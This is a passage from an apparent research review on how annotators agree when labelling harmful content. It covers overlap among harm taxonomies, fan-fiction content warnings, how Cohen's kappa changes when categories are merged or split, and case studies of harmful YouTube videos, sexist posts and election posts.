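When the lists match, their authors may have copied one another or read the same documents. Such a match shows little about what people would write independently, just as agreement between two annotators is weaker evidence if they have seen each other's labels.

Banko and colleagues drew on the published rules of six platforms, including Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, along with a human rights treaty and advice from civil society and health organisations. Jo and colleagues later built their list from earlier taxonomies, including Banko and colleagues', and from the rules of YouTube, TikTok and Meta. The two lists share details as a result. Both refer to identity attacks and identity misrepresentation, and both give "pro-ana", "pro-mia" and "thinspiration" as examples of content that promotes eating disorders. The two groups therefore did not arrive independently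 at the heading "hate and harassment", which both lists use.

The MLCommons group reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and more than ten sets of platform rules before writing its own list, so its method partly explains the overlap it found with 17 other taxonomies. Several of the lists also share contributors. Banko and colleagues thank Bertie Vidgen for detailed feedback, and Vidgen was later first author of the MLCommons paper. Five of its other authors also worked on *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a test based on the AIR 2024 taxonomy.

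Two of the 17 lists look like a single scheme. Detoxify and Jigsaw's Perspective API are both filters for toxic comments, and they have the same entry in all seven columns of the appendix. They are also two of the four lists that cover child sexual exploitation under toxicity, so those four appear to represent at most three separate schemes.

Zeng and colleagues compared three tests for AI models with the 45 categories of AIR 2024. All three tests drew on company policies, and two used OpenAI's and Meta's, which AIR 2024 also drew on. Yet *HEx-PHI* covered 23 of the 45 categories, *HarmBench* 12 and *SALAD-Bench* 32. Twenty-one categories appeared in at most one test, and automated decision-making appeared in none. Shared sources should make lists more alike, so the remaining differences are stronger evidence than the similarities. But these differences are mostly in scope. *HarmBench*, for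 example, concentrates on catastrophic risks, and its developers may well regard the missing categories as harmful.

Laws can also produce agreement without copying. DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies each cover more than 90 per cent of the risk categories in China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which both companies must follow. The wide agreement on child sexual abuse material probably has a similar cause. Such agreement is useful to anyone writing a safety policy, but it depends on the law having already defined the category.

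### Content warnings on fan fiction

Small groups of specialists wrote all of these lists. Content warnings on fan fiction come closer to a folksonomy of harm. On the website Archive of Our Own, fans publish stories about existing characters and add free-form tags, many of which warn readers about distressing material. Unlike most harm categories, these warnings can apply even when the author intends no harm. For example, a sympathetic story about a funeral may carry a warning for death.

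Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2023), in *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem*, collected almost eight million of these works, whose writers had used free tags 53 million times. Volunteers on the site, known as tag wranglers, link variants to a standard tag and put narrower tags under broader ones. For example, they link "#abuse (like a LOT of abuse)" to "Abuse" and put "Sexual Abuse" under it.

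The standard tags were still too numerous and repetitive for training a classifier, so the researchers turned to guides on content warnings from eight universities. They merged near-synonyms, dropped any warning that appeared in only one guide, and ended up with 29 narrow warnings and seven broad ones, such as aggression, discrimination and mental health. They then matched the fans' tags to these 36 warnings. Two people labelled the 2,000 most common tags by hand and found that 620 expressed a warning. For less common tags, the researchers labelled the broadest tag in a cluster and applied that label to every tag the volunteers had placed beneath it. On two hand-labelled samples, this method labelled 94 and 96 per cent of tags correctly.

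Wording varies widely at the most fine-grained level. Wiegmann (2023) counts about 240,000 distinct tags that serve as warnings, out of 9.7 million in all, so a single warning can be phrased in thousands of ways. As in the vocabulary studies, many of these tags differ only in wording.

The seven broad warnings, however, came from the university guides and the researchers' own grouping, so they are not evidence that fans agree on broad categories. The researchers also regrouped the same 29 narrow warnings twice under completely different headings: once by who harms whom and with what intent, and once by whether the harm is physical or psychological.

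A second team built another list of content warnings, called NEON, from 136 guides on the web. The two teams worked at the same time, so comparing their lists is a better test of independent agreement than most of the comparisons above. NEON has 14 broad categories and 76 narrow ones. Some of the broad categories, such as "Disturbing content" and "Parental guidance", do not name a kind of harm. The two teams clearly did not arrive at the same set of broad categories, though NEON's coverage of all media, not only written stories, may explain part of the difference.

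### How consistently authors use the warnings

*Trigger Warnings in Fanfiction* (Heineking, 2024) tested whether writers' warnings match the content of their stories. It compared chapters tagged for one type of abuse with chapters tagged for other types, to see whether the first group used more of the words expected for that type. For emotional abuse, 190 of 343 expected words were significantly more common, and "gaslighting" was about 15 times as frequent. The share was similar for sexual abuse (124 of 232) but lower for physical abuse (130 of 346). "Bruise" was nearly twice as common in chapters tagged for physical abuse, but "spank" was less common. For each type, the expected words as a whole were more frequent, with small to medium effects.

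Authors therefore seem to use these narrow warnings broadly as expected. But like Flickr users, they tagged only their own work, so this doesn't show whether different people would give the same item the same warning. Heineking also compared only chapters that already had an abuse tag, so his results leave out authors who wrote about abuse and gave no warning.

Classifiers provide some indirect evidence of how consistently authors apply warnings. *Trigger Warnings* (Wolska, Wiegmann and colleagues) trained models to predict whether an author had given a story the site's warning for violence. The models reached F1 scores of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means a model finds every warning and raises no false ones. This would be difficult if authors applied the warning at random. When the models predicted all 36 warnings, the score was only about 0.5. Inconsistent tagging could explain part of the drop,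 but many of these warnings are rare, which makes them harder to learn even when authors use them consistently.

Agreement was much lower when outsiders judged short passages. In *If there’s a Trigger Warning, then where’s the Trigger?*, Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues asked three annotators whether each of 4,135 passages needed a particular warning. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.22 for war to 0.52 for racism. At least one annotator wanted a warning on 1,901 passages, but all three agreed on a warning for only 353 of those (19 per cent).

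These low figures arose partly because the instructions asked annotators to imagine a reader who had suffered from the harm in question, and they differed in how easily they thought such a reader would be upset. One annotator wanted a violence warning on 9 per cent of passages, while the other two wanted one on 25 per cent. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the low agreement, since the annotators discussed unclear cases every week and could change their answers, which should have raised it.

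The higher figure for racism, 0.52, needs some caution because many of the racism passages contained strong slurs, which made them easy to recognise. It also comes from new labels, made after the researchers had another person redo the work of one annotator who had consistently disagreed with the other two. All eight warnings in the study were narrow, and annotators judged each separately. Two people who disagreed about a warning for war might still have agreed on one for the broader category of aggression.

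## Whether agreement must fall as categories get finer

The third premise is that annotators who apply one taxonomy to the same items agree more on its broad categories than on its narrow ones. For raw agreement, this is partly arithmetic. Two annotators who both label the loan message "harassment" also agree that it is unsafe, because harassment is a subcategory of unsafe, but two who agree that it is unsafe may still choose different kinds of harm. Splitting a category can therefore lower raw agreement but never raise it.

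Warrens (2011) shows in *Cohen's kappa is a weighted average* that merging two categories raises raw agreement by exactly the share of items that one annotator had put in one of them and the second annotator in the other. A study that reports 90 per cent agreement on safe versus unsafe and 70 per cent on the kind of harm therefore does not by itself show that kinds are harder to judge, because agreement would drop for any annotators who sometimes mixed up two kinds.

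Using finer categories necessarily lowers agreement only if the narrow categories lie wholly inside the broad ones and the broad labels follow from the narrow ones. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, some categories contain both safe and unsafe prompts, so agreement did not have to be higher on safety than on category.

The rule also doesn't apply to comparisons between different lists. Artstein and Poesio cite three schemes for labelling utterances in dialogue, with kappas of 0.83 for 13 labels, 0.90 for 20 and 0.80 for 42. *The GINCO Training Dataset for Web Genre Identification of Documents* (2022) reports an alpha of 0.71 for 24 genres of web page. An older genre scheme reached 0.66 on its eight main categories and 0.53 on its 56 subcategories. The texts and annotators differed, so these figures don't show that longer lists are easier, but a long list can evidently be more reliable than a short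 one.

### Why kappa can move either way

Splitting a category also lowers the agreement expected by chance, so kappa can rise even when raw agreement falls. *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* (Warrens, 2010) proves that in any table with three or more categories, apart from trivial cases, merging some pair of categories raises kappa and merging another pair lowers it. *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased* (Warrens, 2012) extends the result to several annotators.

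His example uses data from 1960, in which the fathers and mothers of 200 children separately chose which of three personality descriptions best fitted their oldest child.

| Categories | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All three types | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Types 1 and 2 merged | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Types 1 and 3 merged | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Types 2 and 3 merged | 0.78 | 0.56 |

Merging types 1 and 2 raises raw agreement the most and is the only merger that lowers kappa. Parents split between these two types on 12 per cent of the children, more than between any other pair. But these were also the most common types, and random choices would have produced such a split on 33 per cent. Kappa falls because the merger discards a distinction that the parents were making fairly well.

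Under Warrens's condition, merging two categories raises kappa only if the ratio of observed mismatches to those expected by chance is larger for the two categories than for the whole table. The whole table's ratio is 0.30/0.59, or 0.51. The ratio for the pair above is 0.12/0.33, or 0.36, so merging that pair does not raise kappa. The ratio for types 2 and 3 is 0.89, so merging them raises it.

Kappa at the top level of a taxonomy therefore depends on how the taxonomy groups its categories. Warrens also uses a table of occupational status for 3,500 British fathers and sons, where kappa is 0.18 with five classes. Merging classes 2 to 5 raises it to 0.41, while merging 1, 3 and 5 into one group and 2 and 4 into another lowers it to −0.28. The second grouping is unrealistic, but harm taxonomies do differ in which heading they put a harm under. If annotators mostly confuse harassment with blackmail,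 and the taxonomy puts these under separate headings, computing kappa on the headings instead of the categories may not raise it.

Merging categories that people confuse raises kappa considerably. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), three lexicographers independently chose the dictionary sense of a word in each of 363 passages. All three chose the same sense 35.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then re-scored the same choices after merging closely related senses, such as the everyday and legal meanings of "evidence". Three-way agreement rose to 63.1 per cent, and Fleiss's kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.74.

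Part of that rise reflects easier guessing, because the average number of senses to choose from fell from 7.7 to 4.2. Kappa, corrected for the number of senses each word has, still rose substantially, from 0.43 to 0.60. The researchers chose passages where AI models disagreed with the existing label, so agreement on ordinary text would presumably be higher at both levels.

### An example with 200 items

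Suppose two annotators label 200 responses. They agree that 90 are safe and 70 are unsafe, and they disagree on the other 40, with each calling 20 of these unsafe. Raw agreement is 160/200, or 0.80. Each annotator calls 110 responses safe and 90 unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and kappa is 0.295/0.495, or 0.60.

If the unsafe category is split into harassment and fraud, and each annotator uses the two equally often, chance agreement falls to 0.55² + 0.225² + 0.225² = 0.404. The new raw agreement depends on how often the annotators choose the same category for the 70 responses that both call unsafe.

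| Same kind chosen, out of 70 | Raw agreement | Kappa, three labels | Kappa on kind alone, within the 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 62 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 70 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

If the annotators always choose the same kind of harm, raw agreement stays at 0.80 and kappa rises from 0.60 to 0.66. Kappa falls if they choose the same kind for fewer than about 62 of the 70 responses (88 per cent).

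This threshold is high because annotators who agree well on "unsafe" have more chances to disagree about the kind of harm. If they had labelled at random, both would have called only about 40 responses unsafe, and they would have chosen different kinds for about 20 of those. In fact, both called 70 responses unsafe. Their disagreement about safety was 40 per cent of the chance level (0.20/0.495), so to keep kappa at 0.60, they can disagree about kind at most 40 per cent as often as the 20 times expected by chance, which allows only eight mismatches among the 70 responses.

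*AStockArena* (2026), a test of AI agents that make investment decisions, reports a result close to the bottom row. Two annotators gave each of 1,293 records one of four labels, and all 72 of their disagreements were between "coherent" and "partially coherent". Merging the three labels other than "coherent" removed none of these disagreements, so raw agreement stayed at 94.4 per cent. Kappa was slightly higher with four labels (0.490) than with two (0.483).

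### Conditional agreement as the fair test

The last column of the table shows conditional agreement, which is agreement on the narrow category among items that both annotators placed in the same broad one. In the top row, they choose the same narrow category for 40 of 70 responses, or 57 per cent. Guessing between two equally common categories would give 50 per cent agreement, so the conditional kappa is only 0.14.

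It is the fairest test of the claim that people agree on broad categories and differ on narrow ones, because it separates the two judgments. The 40 responses on which the annotators disagree about safety lower the ordinary kappa at both levels, but they are not evidence of whether the annotators can tell harassment from fraud. In the row with 60 matches, the annotators distinguish the two kinds of harm (0.71) better than they distinguish safe from unsafe (0.60), even though raw agreement and kappa both fall after the split, as one would expect if the claim were true.

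*Measuring annotator agreement in a complex hierarchical dialogue act annotation scheme* (Geertzen and Bunt, 2006) used a similar method. Annotators labelled each utterance's function in a conversation under up to 11 headings, such as turn-taking and feedback. Geertzen and Bunt calculated kappa for a heading only where both annotators had used it, and reported how often that happened. For turn-taking, kappa was 0.82, but both annotators had used the heading in only 18 per cent of the cases where at least one had. In the 200-item example, the equivalent share is 70 out of 110, or 64 per cent.

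Conditional kappa should be reported with this second figure, because annotators might agree perfectly on the kind of harm in the few responses they both call unsafe while usually disagreeing about which responses are unsafe. These responses are also probably the clearer ones, so conditional kappa may overstate how well annotators would classify harder cases. Calculating conditional kappa also requires the full table of who chose which label, which nobody can reconstruct from two published kappas.

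### Rare categories

Splitting a category produces rarer categories, and kappa can be low for a rare category even when raw agreement is high. For *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether language models can find wording in news articles that biases readers, two annotators looked for appeals to popularity (the bandwagon effect) in 50 articles. They agreed on 45 articles, but kappa was only 0.23. One marked three articles and the other four, so the agreement expected by chance was already 0.87.

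Artstein and Poesio argue that the low score, which some researchers call paradoxical, is justified because annotators can agree on most items without being able to recognise the rare ones. They show that kappa for a rare category is roughly the share of one annotator's positive labels that the other annotator also gave. The figures in *BAIT* imply that both annotators marked only one of the six articles that at least one of them had marked. The kappa of 0.23 reflects this small overlap better than the 90 per cent agreement figure does.

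A narrow category can have a lower kappa than a broad one even if annotators make errors at the same rate on both, because kappa falls as a category gets rarer. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, give a formula for two annotators who each get a fixed share of yes-or-no decisions wrong at random. If each gets 10 per cent wrong, kappa is 0.64 when half the items belong to the category, 0.53 when a fifth do, and 0.25 when one in twenty does. The low kappa still reflects a real problem, since at one in twenty about two-thirds of the annotators' "yes" labels would be wrong.

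Researchers sometimes report Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa. AC1 uses a different formula for chance agreement and stays high when one category dominates. For a yes-or-no label with prevalence *p*, kappa's chance term is *p*² + (1 − *p*)² and AC1's is 2*p*(1 − *p*). If two annotators each applied a label at random to one record in twenty, their AC1 would be about 0.90. In *AStockArena*, AC1 was 0.94, although of the 82 records that at least one annotator labelled "partially coherent", only 10 got that label from both. Menzner and Leidner treat AC1 as measuring something different from kappa, and advise researchers to choose their main coefficient before seeing the results.

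A rare category can still have high kappa if people recognise it easily. Warrens's 2011 paper includes a table of 2,574 people's religious affiliation at age 16 and in 2004. Kappa was 0.86 for Jewish, the rarest of the four categories at about 2.5 per cent, and 0.36 for "none or other". The table compares one group's answers at two dates rather than two annotators' labels, but kappa is calculated the same way.

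Warrens also proves that the overall kappa is a weighted average of the kappas for each category against the rest, in which rare categories usually carry little weight. In the religion table, the Jewish category carries about 4 per cent of the weight. A harm taxonomy could therefore have a respectable overall kappa even if annotators hardly agreed on a rare and serious harm, so he recommends reporting a figure for each category too.

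Kappa can be lower for the broad division when one of its categories is rare. Artstein and Poesio give an invented example of two annotators dividing a text of 50 utterances into segments. With a few long segments, they disagree on two utterances and kappa is 0.65. With many short ones, they disagree on six, but kappa is 0.75 because boundaries are no longer rare. The same could happen with ordinary chatbot traffic, where few responses are unsafe.

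### Items with several labels

If annotators can choose several labels, a measure that counts only exact matches scores partial overlap as complete disagreement. For example, if one annotator labels the loan message "harassment" and "non-violent crime" and another labels it "harassment" and "privacy", they score zero even though both chose "harassment".

Measures that give partial credit score this case differently. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared labels by the number of distinct labels the two annotators used, which gives 1/3 here. MASI, a related measure, reduces the score further for this kind of overlap, but reduces it less when one annotator's labels are all among the other's. Hamming agreement is the share of all categories that the annotators either both chose or both left out. With seven categories, they match on five, which gives 0.71, while the same labels give 0.94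 with 31 categories.

Under Hamming agreement, finer categories can therefore raise raw agreement. If unsafe is divided into seven kinds instead of two in the 200-item example, and the annotators still choose the same kind for only 40 of the 70 responses, exact agreement stays at 0.65. Hamming agreement is 0.93, higher than the 0.80 agreement on safe versus unsafe, because it counts each kind that neither annotator chose as a match.

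Menzner and Leidner show how unused categories can inflate an agreement score, using four sentences from news articles in which three annotators looked for 31 kinds of bias. All three chose identical labels for only one sentence, yet Hamming agreement was 0.91. Correcting for chance with the actual frequency of each label reduced it to 0.23, while AC1 gave 0.90. The annotators had never used 20 of the 31 labels. Removing those lowered raw agreement to 0.76 and AC1 to 0.65, but the 0.23 did not change. Four sentences are far too few to judge the annotators. Counting unused categories is reasonable only if every annotator really considered every category.

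Partial credit can also be based on how the taxonomy groups its categories. The GINCO researchers counted a partial match when two annotators' main labels belonged to the same group of genres, or when one annotator's main label was the other's second choice. They found full agreement on 73 per cent of texts, partial agreement on 19 per cent and none on 8 per cent. This breakdown is easier to interpret than a single coefficient, but it does not correct for chance.

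Geertzen and Bunt modified kappa to give partial credit for related labels. Two labels one level apart on the same branch, such as "yes-no question" and "check", a kind of yes-no question, counted as 0.75 of a match. Labels two levels apart counted as 0.56. Kappa rose from 0.21 to 0.57 for one kind of feedback and from 0.47 to 0.71 for utterances about the task. This method would give credit for choosing "Biography" where a colleague chose "Autobiography", but none for choosing harassment where a colleague chose fraud, since neither contains the other. The researchers chose 0.75 only because they thought it plausible. Artstein and Poesio doubt that the higher scores are a better guide to agreement, and point out that the labels people confuse may not be neighbours in the hierarchy. In *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation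 Tasks*, Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022) say the main obstacles to using Krippendorff's alpha on complex labels are choosing the distance between labels and interpreting the result.

### Credit for near misses on a scale

For severity ratings, the analyst chooses how much credit to give ratings that are close but not identical. James describes two common versions of weighted kappa. On a five-point scale, the linear version gives ratings one step apart 0.75 of the credit for an exact match, and the quadratic version gives them 0.94.

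Two measures can rank the same data in opposite orders. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) collected 82,256 ratings of how harmful eight AI models' responses were, on a scale from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). The prompts, some with images, were attempts to provoke harmful answers. The paper reports both alpha and AC2, a version of AC1 that gives credit for near misses.

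| Model | Share of ratings that were "not at all harmful" | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Annotators agreed much more about Pixtral 12B than about either Claude model when agreement was measured by alpha, but they agreed more about Claude when it was measured by AC2. Ford and colleagues explain that most disagreements about Claude were by a single step, which AC2 penalises only lightly. When almost every rating is 1, chance would produce very little disagreement, so even small disagreements lower alpha a lot.

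Skewed ratings cannot be the whole explanation, however. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same share of ratings at the bottom of the scale, but their alphas were 0.94 and 0.36. Generic refusals, which are easy to rate, made up 63 per cent of GPT-4o's ratings and about 1 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Annotators also rated Claude's responses "mildly harmful" more often (11 per cent against 4), and across all the models they disagreed most about the line between the bottom two ratings. Claude's high AC2 shows that two annotators seldom gave the same response very different ratings, but its low alpha shows that their ratings were a poor guide to which responses were more harmful.

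## Agreement on kinds of harm in online posts and videos

Studies of online posts and videos can test the third premise if the same people judge the same items at two levels. In this section, the broad level is whether an item is harmful or sexist, and the narrow level is what kind of harm or sexism it contains. Few projects report results for both levels in a way that allows a fair comparison.

### Harmful videos on YouTube

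In *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) had people label 19,422 YouTube videos using the six headings of Jo and colleagues' video taxonomy. They found the videos by searching for phrases such as "get rich quick" and by going through channels with a reputation for harmful content. Most of the videos are therefore harmful or close to it, although a search for "suicide" also turns up prevention videos.

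Ten communication students, whom the dataset paper calls domain experts, trained on the taxonomy and then labelled the videos over four months. Usually only one student labelled each video. Three crowd annotators also labelled each one, drawn from a pool of 544 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Both groups marked videos as harmful or harmless and chose one or more kinds of harm for the harmful ones.

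Pairs of students labelled 2,225 of the videos so that the researchers could measure agreement. The students seem to have agreed better on the kind of harm than on whether there was any. Jo and Wojcieszak report a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 for the kind of harm, while the companion paper by Jo and colleagues gives a kappa of only 0.37 for harmful versus harmless. Jo and Wojcieszak also report 0.88 for harmful versus harmless, but that figure is raw agreement, so the difference between 0.88 and 0.76 is not evidence of the drop that the premise predicts.

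Jo and colleagues prefer the raw agreement figure because 81 per cent of the videos were harmful and such an imbalance lowers kappa, but the imbalance also inflates raw agreement.

However, the kappas of 0.37 and 0.76 are both open to doubt. Two students who each mark 81 per cent of videos harmful would agree on 69 per cent by chance, so raw agreement of 88 per cent should give a kappa of about 0.61, not 0.37. Jo and colleagues also report an AC1 of 0.72, which, like the 0.37, fits a raw agreement of about 81 per cent. They averaged their results over six groups of annotators, which may explain the mismatch. Their comparison of kinds covers eight labels, the six harms plus "harmless" and "unavailable". If the 0.76 also covers all eight, it counts two students as agreeing when both found that YouTube had removed a video. The study doesn't support the idea that the broad question was easier,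 but it doesn't firmly establish the opposite either.

The students' raw agreement varied widely from one kind of harm to another.

| Kind of harm | At first | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Addictive | 87% | 96% |
| Sexual | 78% | 95% |
| Clickbait | 77% | 81% |
| Physical | 72% | 90% |
| Information | 71% | 91% |
| Hate and harassment | 59% | 85% |

Jo and colleagues suggest that hate depends on context and on what people say as well as what they show, whereas sexual content is easy to see. The students met regularly to discuss unclear cases, so the second column in particular does not reflect people working independently.

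These percentages probably leave out videos that neither student put in the category. Clickbait, the students' most frequent choice, had a share of only 17.7 per cent. If videos that neither student put in the category counted as agreement, two people choosing at random would agree on about 71 per cent of videos for a category of that size, so 59 per cent for hate would be worse than guessing. If those videos are left out, both students chose hate for 59 per cent of the videos that at least one of them labelled as hate, which is a fairly good result.

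### What the crowd agreed on

The crowd annotators agreed much less, with an alpha of 0.21 on the broad question of whether a video was harmful or harmless. At least two of the three annotators marked 12,668 videos harmful, but for 39 per cent of these, no two annotators chose the same kind of harm.

Some of the 39 per cent comes from disagreement about whether a video was harmful at all, rather than about the kind of harm. A video counted as harmful if two of the three annotators said so. If the third thought it harmless, that annotator named no kind of harm, so the other two had to choose the same kind to produce a majority.

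The crowd also agreed more than chance would predict. If three people each picked one of six equally common kinds at random, all three would choose different kinds 56 per cent of the time. With two people, the figure would be 83 per cent. This comparison is rough because annotators could pick several kinds and some kinds were more common than others, which makes chance matches more likely. Still, alpha on the broad question was 0.21, so it is not clear that the crowd agreed any less about kinds of harm.

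By majority vote, the crowd marked as harmful 75 per cent of the videos that the students had called harmful and 71 per cent of those they had called harmless, so the crowd's judgement of whether a video was harmful barely predicted the students'. On the videos that the students considered harmful, the crowd chose exactly the same set of harms as the students 14 per cent of the time. It agreed with the students most on sexual harms and least on clickbait.

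The researchers took some care in recruiting the crowd annotators, who held Mechanical Turk's "Master" status, rewrote the six definitions in their own words and passed a test on five videos. But half of them spent 18 minutes or less on a batch of 25 videos, or about 44 seconds or less per video.

Conditional agreement, meaning how often two annotators who both thought a video harmful chose the same kind of harm, would properly separate the broad and fine-grained levels. It can't be calculated from the public dataset, which gives only the crowd's majority labels.

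### Sexist posts at three levels

The best data for trained annotators come from EDOS, a sexism dataset that Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) present in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*. It contains 20,000 posts, half from Reddit and half from Gab, a social network with many far-right users. Annotators first decided whether a post was sexist. If it was, they chose one of four categories (threats, derogation, animosity and prejudiced discussion) and then one of 11 narrower kinds. Animosity, for example, includes backhanded compliments such as calling women "delicate flowers".

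Nineteen women labelled the posts, three to a post, after passing a test on 200 posts. Kirk and colleagues wanted them to apply the written guidelines and not their own views of sexism. Experts settled every case where the three were not unanimous on the broad question or where no two of them chose the same category or kind. The paper reports no agreement coefficient, but it compares the women with a crowd of 176 people on the 200 test posts, 57 of which were sexist. Seven members of the crowd labelled each post.

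| Question | Crowd majority correct | Trained majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not | 96% of sexist posts, 4% of the others | 96% of all posts |
| Which of four categories | 28% | 84% |
| Which of 11 kinds | 14% | 72% |

On the first question, the crowd's majority called almost everything sexist, so it was right on only about 30 per cent of the 200 posts. Someone who marked nothing as sexist would have been right on 72 per cent. On the two narrower questions, the crowd did only a little better than random guessing, which would score 25 and 9 per cent.

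For the trained women, accuracy falls at each step, from 96 to 84 to 72 per cent, but the last figure includes posts for which they had already chosen the wrong category. They placed about 48 of the 57 sexist posts in the right category and gave about 41 the right kind. If every post given the right kind was also in the right category, they chose the right kind for 41 of those 48 posts, or 85 per cent. On that assumption, picking the kind within the right category was no harder than picking the category.

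That calculation uses 57 posts and measures how often a majority of the women matched a reference label, which can be high even when individual women often differ. Still, it shows how accuracy can fall steadily down a taxonomy even when the lowest level is not the hardest.

### Counting "not sexist" as a kind

Agreement on the narrow labels looks much lower in a reanalysis of EDOS. In *Explaining Matters*, Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025) counted how often all three annotators gave a post the same narrow label. The table covers the 4,854 posts whose final label was sexist.

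| Category | Kind | Posts | All three the same | All three different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Threats of harm | 80 | 16% | 44% |
| Threats | Incitement | 363 | 20% | 39% |
| Derogation | Descriptive attacks | 1,024 | 18% | 32% |
| Derogation | Aggressive and emotive attacks | 961 | 17% | 34% |
| Derogation | Dehumanising attacks | 286 | 14% | 40% |
| Animosity | Casual use of slurs | 910 | 29% | 22% |
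| Animosity | Gender stereotypes | 596 | 7% | 62% |
| Animosity | Backhanded compliments | 91 | 0% | 79% |
| Animosity | Condescending advice | 68 | 3% | 57% |
| Prejudiced discussion | Supporting mistreatment of individuals | 107 | 8% | 51% |
| Prejudiced discussion | Supporting systemic discrimination | 368 | 10% | 50% |

Across all the kinds, the three women gave the same narrow label to about 17 per cent of these posts. Khan and colleagues see this as evidence that the kinds are hard to tell apart.

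Part of the disagreement, though, is about whether the posts were sexist at all. A post could be labeled "sexist" without a unanimous vote, because experts decided the split cases. If two of the three women chose "descriptive attacks" and the third voted "not sexist", the post could not count as full agreement on the kind of sexism. The table has to include such posts, since its totals add up to every sexist post in the dataset. Khan and colleagues also list "none-sexist" among the labels in another of their tables.

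Unanimity among three people is also a strict standard. If each woman independently chose the final label 55 per cent of the time, all three would choose it on about 17 per cent of posts. Most other studies report agreement between pairs, so the 17 per cent is not directly comparable with their figures.

Merging the 11 kinds into four categories would not remove all of the disagreement, because similar kinds fall into different categories. For example, hostile generalisations about women's abilities count as derogation, while stereotypes about how men's and women's brains differ count as animosity. A slur counts as derogation if it is used to attack a woman and as animosity if it is used casually.

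Kirk and colleagues publicly released each woman's labels, so a researcher could run a better test by taking the posts that two annotators both called sexist and calculating kappa on the kind of sexism alone. The published percentages are not enough for this, because they do not show how many of the mismatches were votes of "not sexist".

### Grades of sexism

A German dataset shows more clearly that annotators agree more on broad categories than on fine-grained ones, though its fine-grained categories are grades of severity, not kinds of harm. In *Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments* (2022), annotators rated comments from 0 for no sexism to 4 for the most severe. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.36 when the five grades were treated as unordered labels and 0.60 when the ratings were reduced to sexist or not.

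Most of this gap comes from counting small differences between grades as complete disagreement. The annotators often chose different grades, but these were rarely far apart. Alpha rises to 0.64, slightly above the figure for the broad question, when it is calculated using the order of the grades.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of conditional agreement, meaning how often two annotators who both saw sexism gave it the same grade. Pairs of annotators matched on the broad question 82 per cent of the time and on the exact grade 66 per cent of the time, so in 16 per cent of pairs both saw sexism but graded it differently. The 82 per cent and the alpha of 0.60 together imply that about a third of all ratings were above zero, assuming that fewer than half were. Both annotators would then have seen sexism in about a quarter of pairs and given the same grade in only a little over a third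 of those, so conditional agreement on the exact grade was low.

### Studies in which the broad question did no better

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *SWSR*, collected 8,969 Chinese comments from the social network Sina Weibo, and three PhD students labelled them independently. Agreement was 82.3 per cent on whether a comment was sexist. For comments already marked as sexist, agreement was lower on the category of sexism (76.8 per cent) but higher on the type of target (85.5 per cent).

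These figures come close to conditional agreement, because the two finer questions applied only to comments already marked as sexist. However, they are not corrected for chance, and the type of target is not a kind of harm. As with the types of disability in *DisaBench*, people may find it easier to identify whom a comment is about than to say what is wrong with it.

Crowd annotators can fail almost completely to agree on the broad question. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) reports an alpha of 0.02, hardly better than chance, among people in the United Kingdom who relabeled posts from EDOS and an earlier misogyny dataset. These annotators lived in the same country as the original ones and received the relevant parts of the original guidelines. Their majority labels were closer to the original labels.

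This result and that of Kirk and colleagues, whose crowd annotators called nearly every post sexist, suggest that a simple question can still be hard to answer. An annotator answering "Is this sexist?" has to decide how much counts, while some of the narrower questions only require checking whether a post contains something specific, such as a threat. This may be one reason for the pattern, but these studies did not test it directly.

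### Kinds judged one at a time

Some projects skip the broad question and ask about each kind of harm separately. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, collected nearly 100,000 posts about the 2024 US presidential election from X, formerly Twitter. Thirty-four crowd annotators labelled a random sample of 1,000, with three working independently on each post. They answered yes or no for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire, and could say yes to several or none.

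Average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.43 for conspiracy, 0.32 for hate speech, 0.23 for sensationalism, 0.21 for speculation and 0.16 for satire. The order was different for raw agreement, which was 92 per cent for satire, 91 for hate speech, 83 for conspiracy and 68 for sensationalism. Satire and hate speech were rare, so annotators agreed on most posts by answering no. Sensationalism was common, so its low kappa is harder to attribute to prevalence.

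The paper's summary gives a much higher average alpha, 0.62, but this comes from the best set of annotations in each category, out of 193 sets. Across all the sets, alpha averaged 0.21 for sensationalism, 0.18 for hate speech, 0.15 for speculation and 0.11 for satire. Anyone using the labels would want to know the typical agreement, which the higher figure does not show.

Each set contained 25 posts, so a rare category might appear only once or twice in a set, and a single disagreement could change kappa a lot. Even for conspiracy, the most reliable category, kappa ranged from 0.08 to 0.75. The averages for hate speech and satire are not precise to two decimal places.

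Wang and colleagues found that annotators agreed more on some narrow kinds of harm than on others. Their results can't show whether people agree more on a broader question, because the annotators never had to say whether a post was harmful overall. One could count a post as harmful if an annotator said yes to any of the five categories, but this could include harmless satire, since two people can agree that a post makes fun of a politician and both think it harmless. The figures for each category also don't show how often two annotators who both found something wrong with a post chose the same label.

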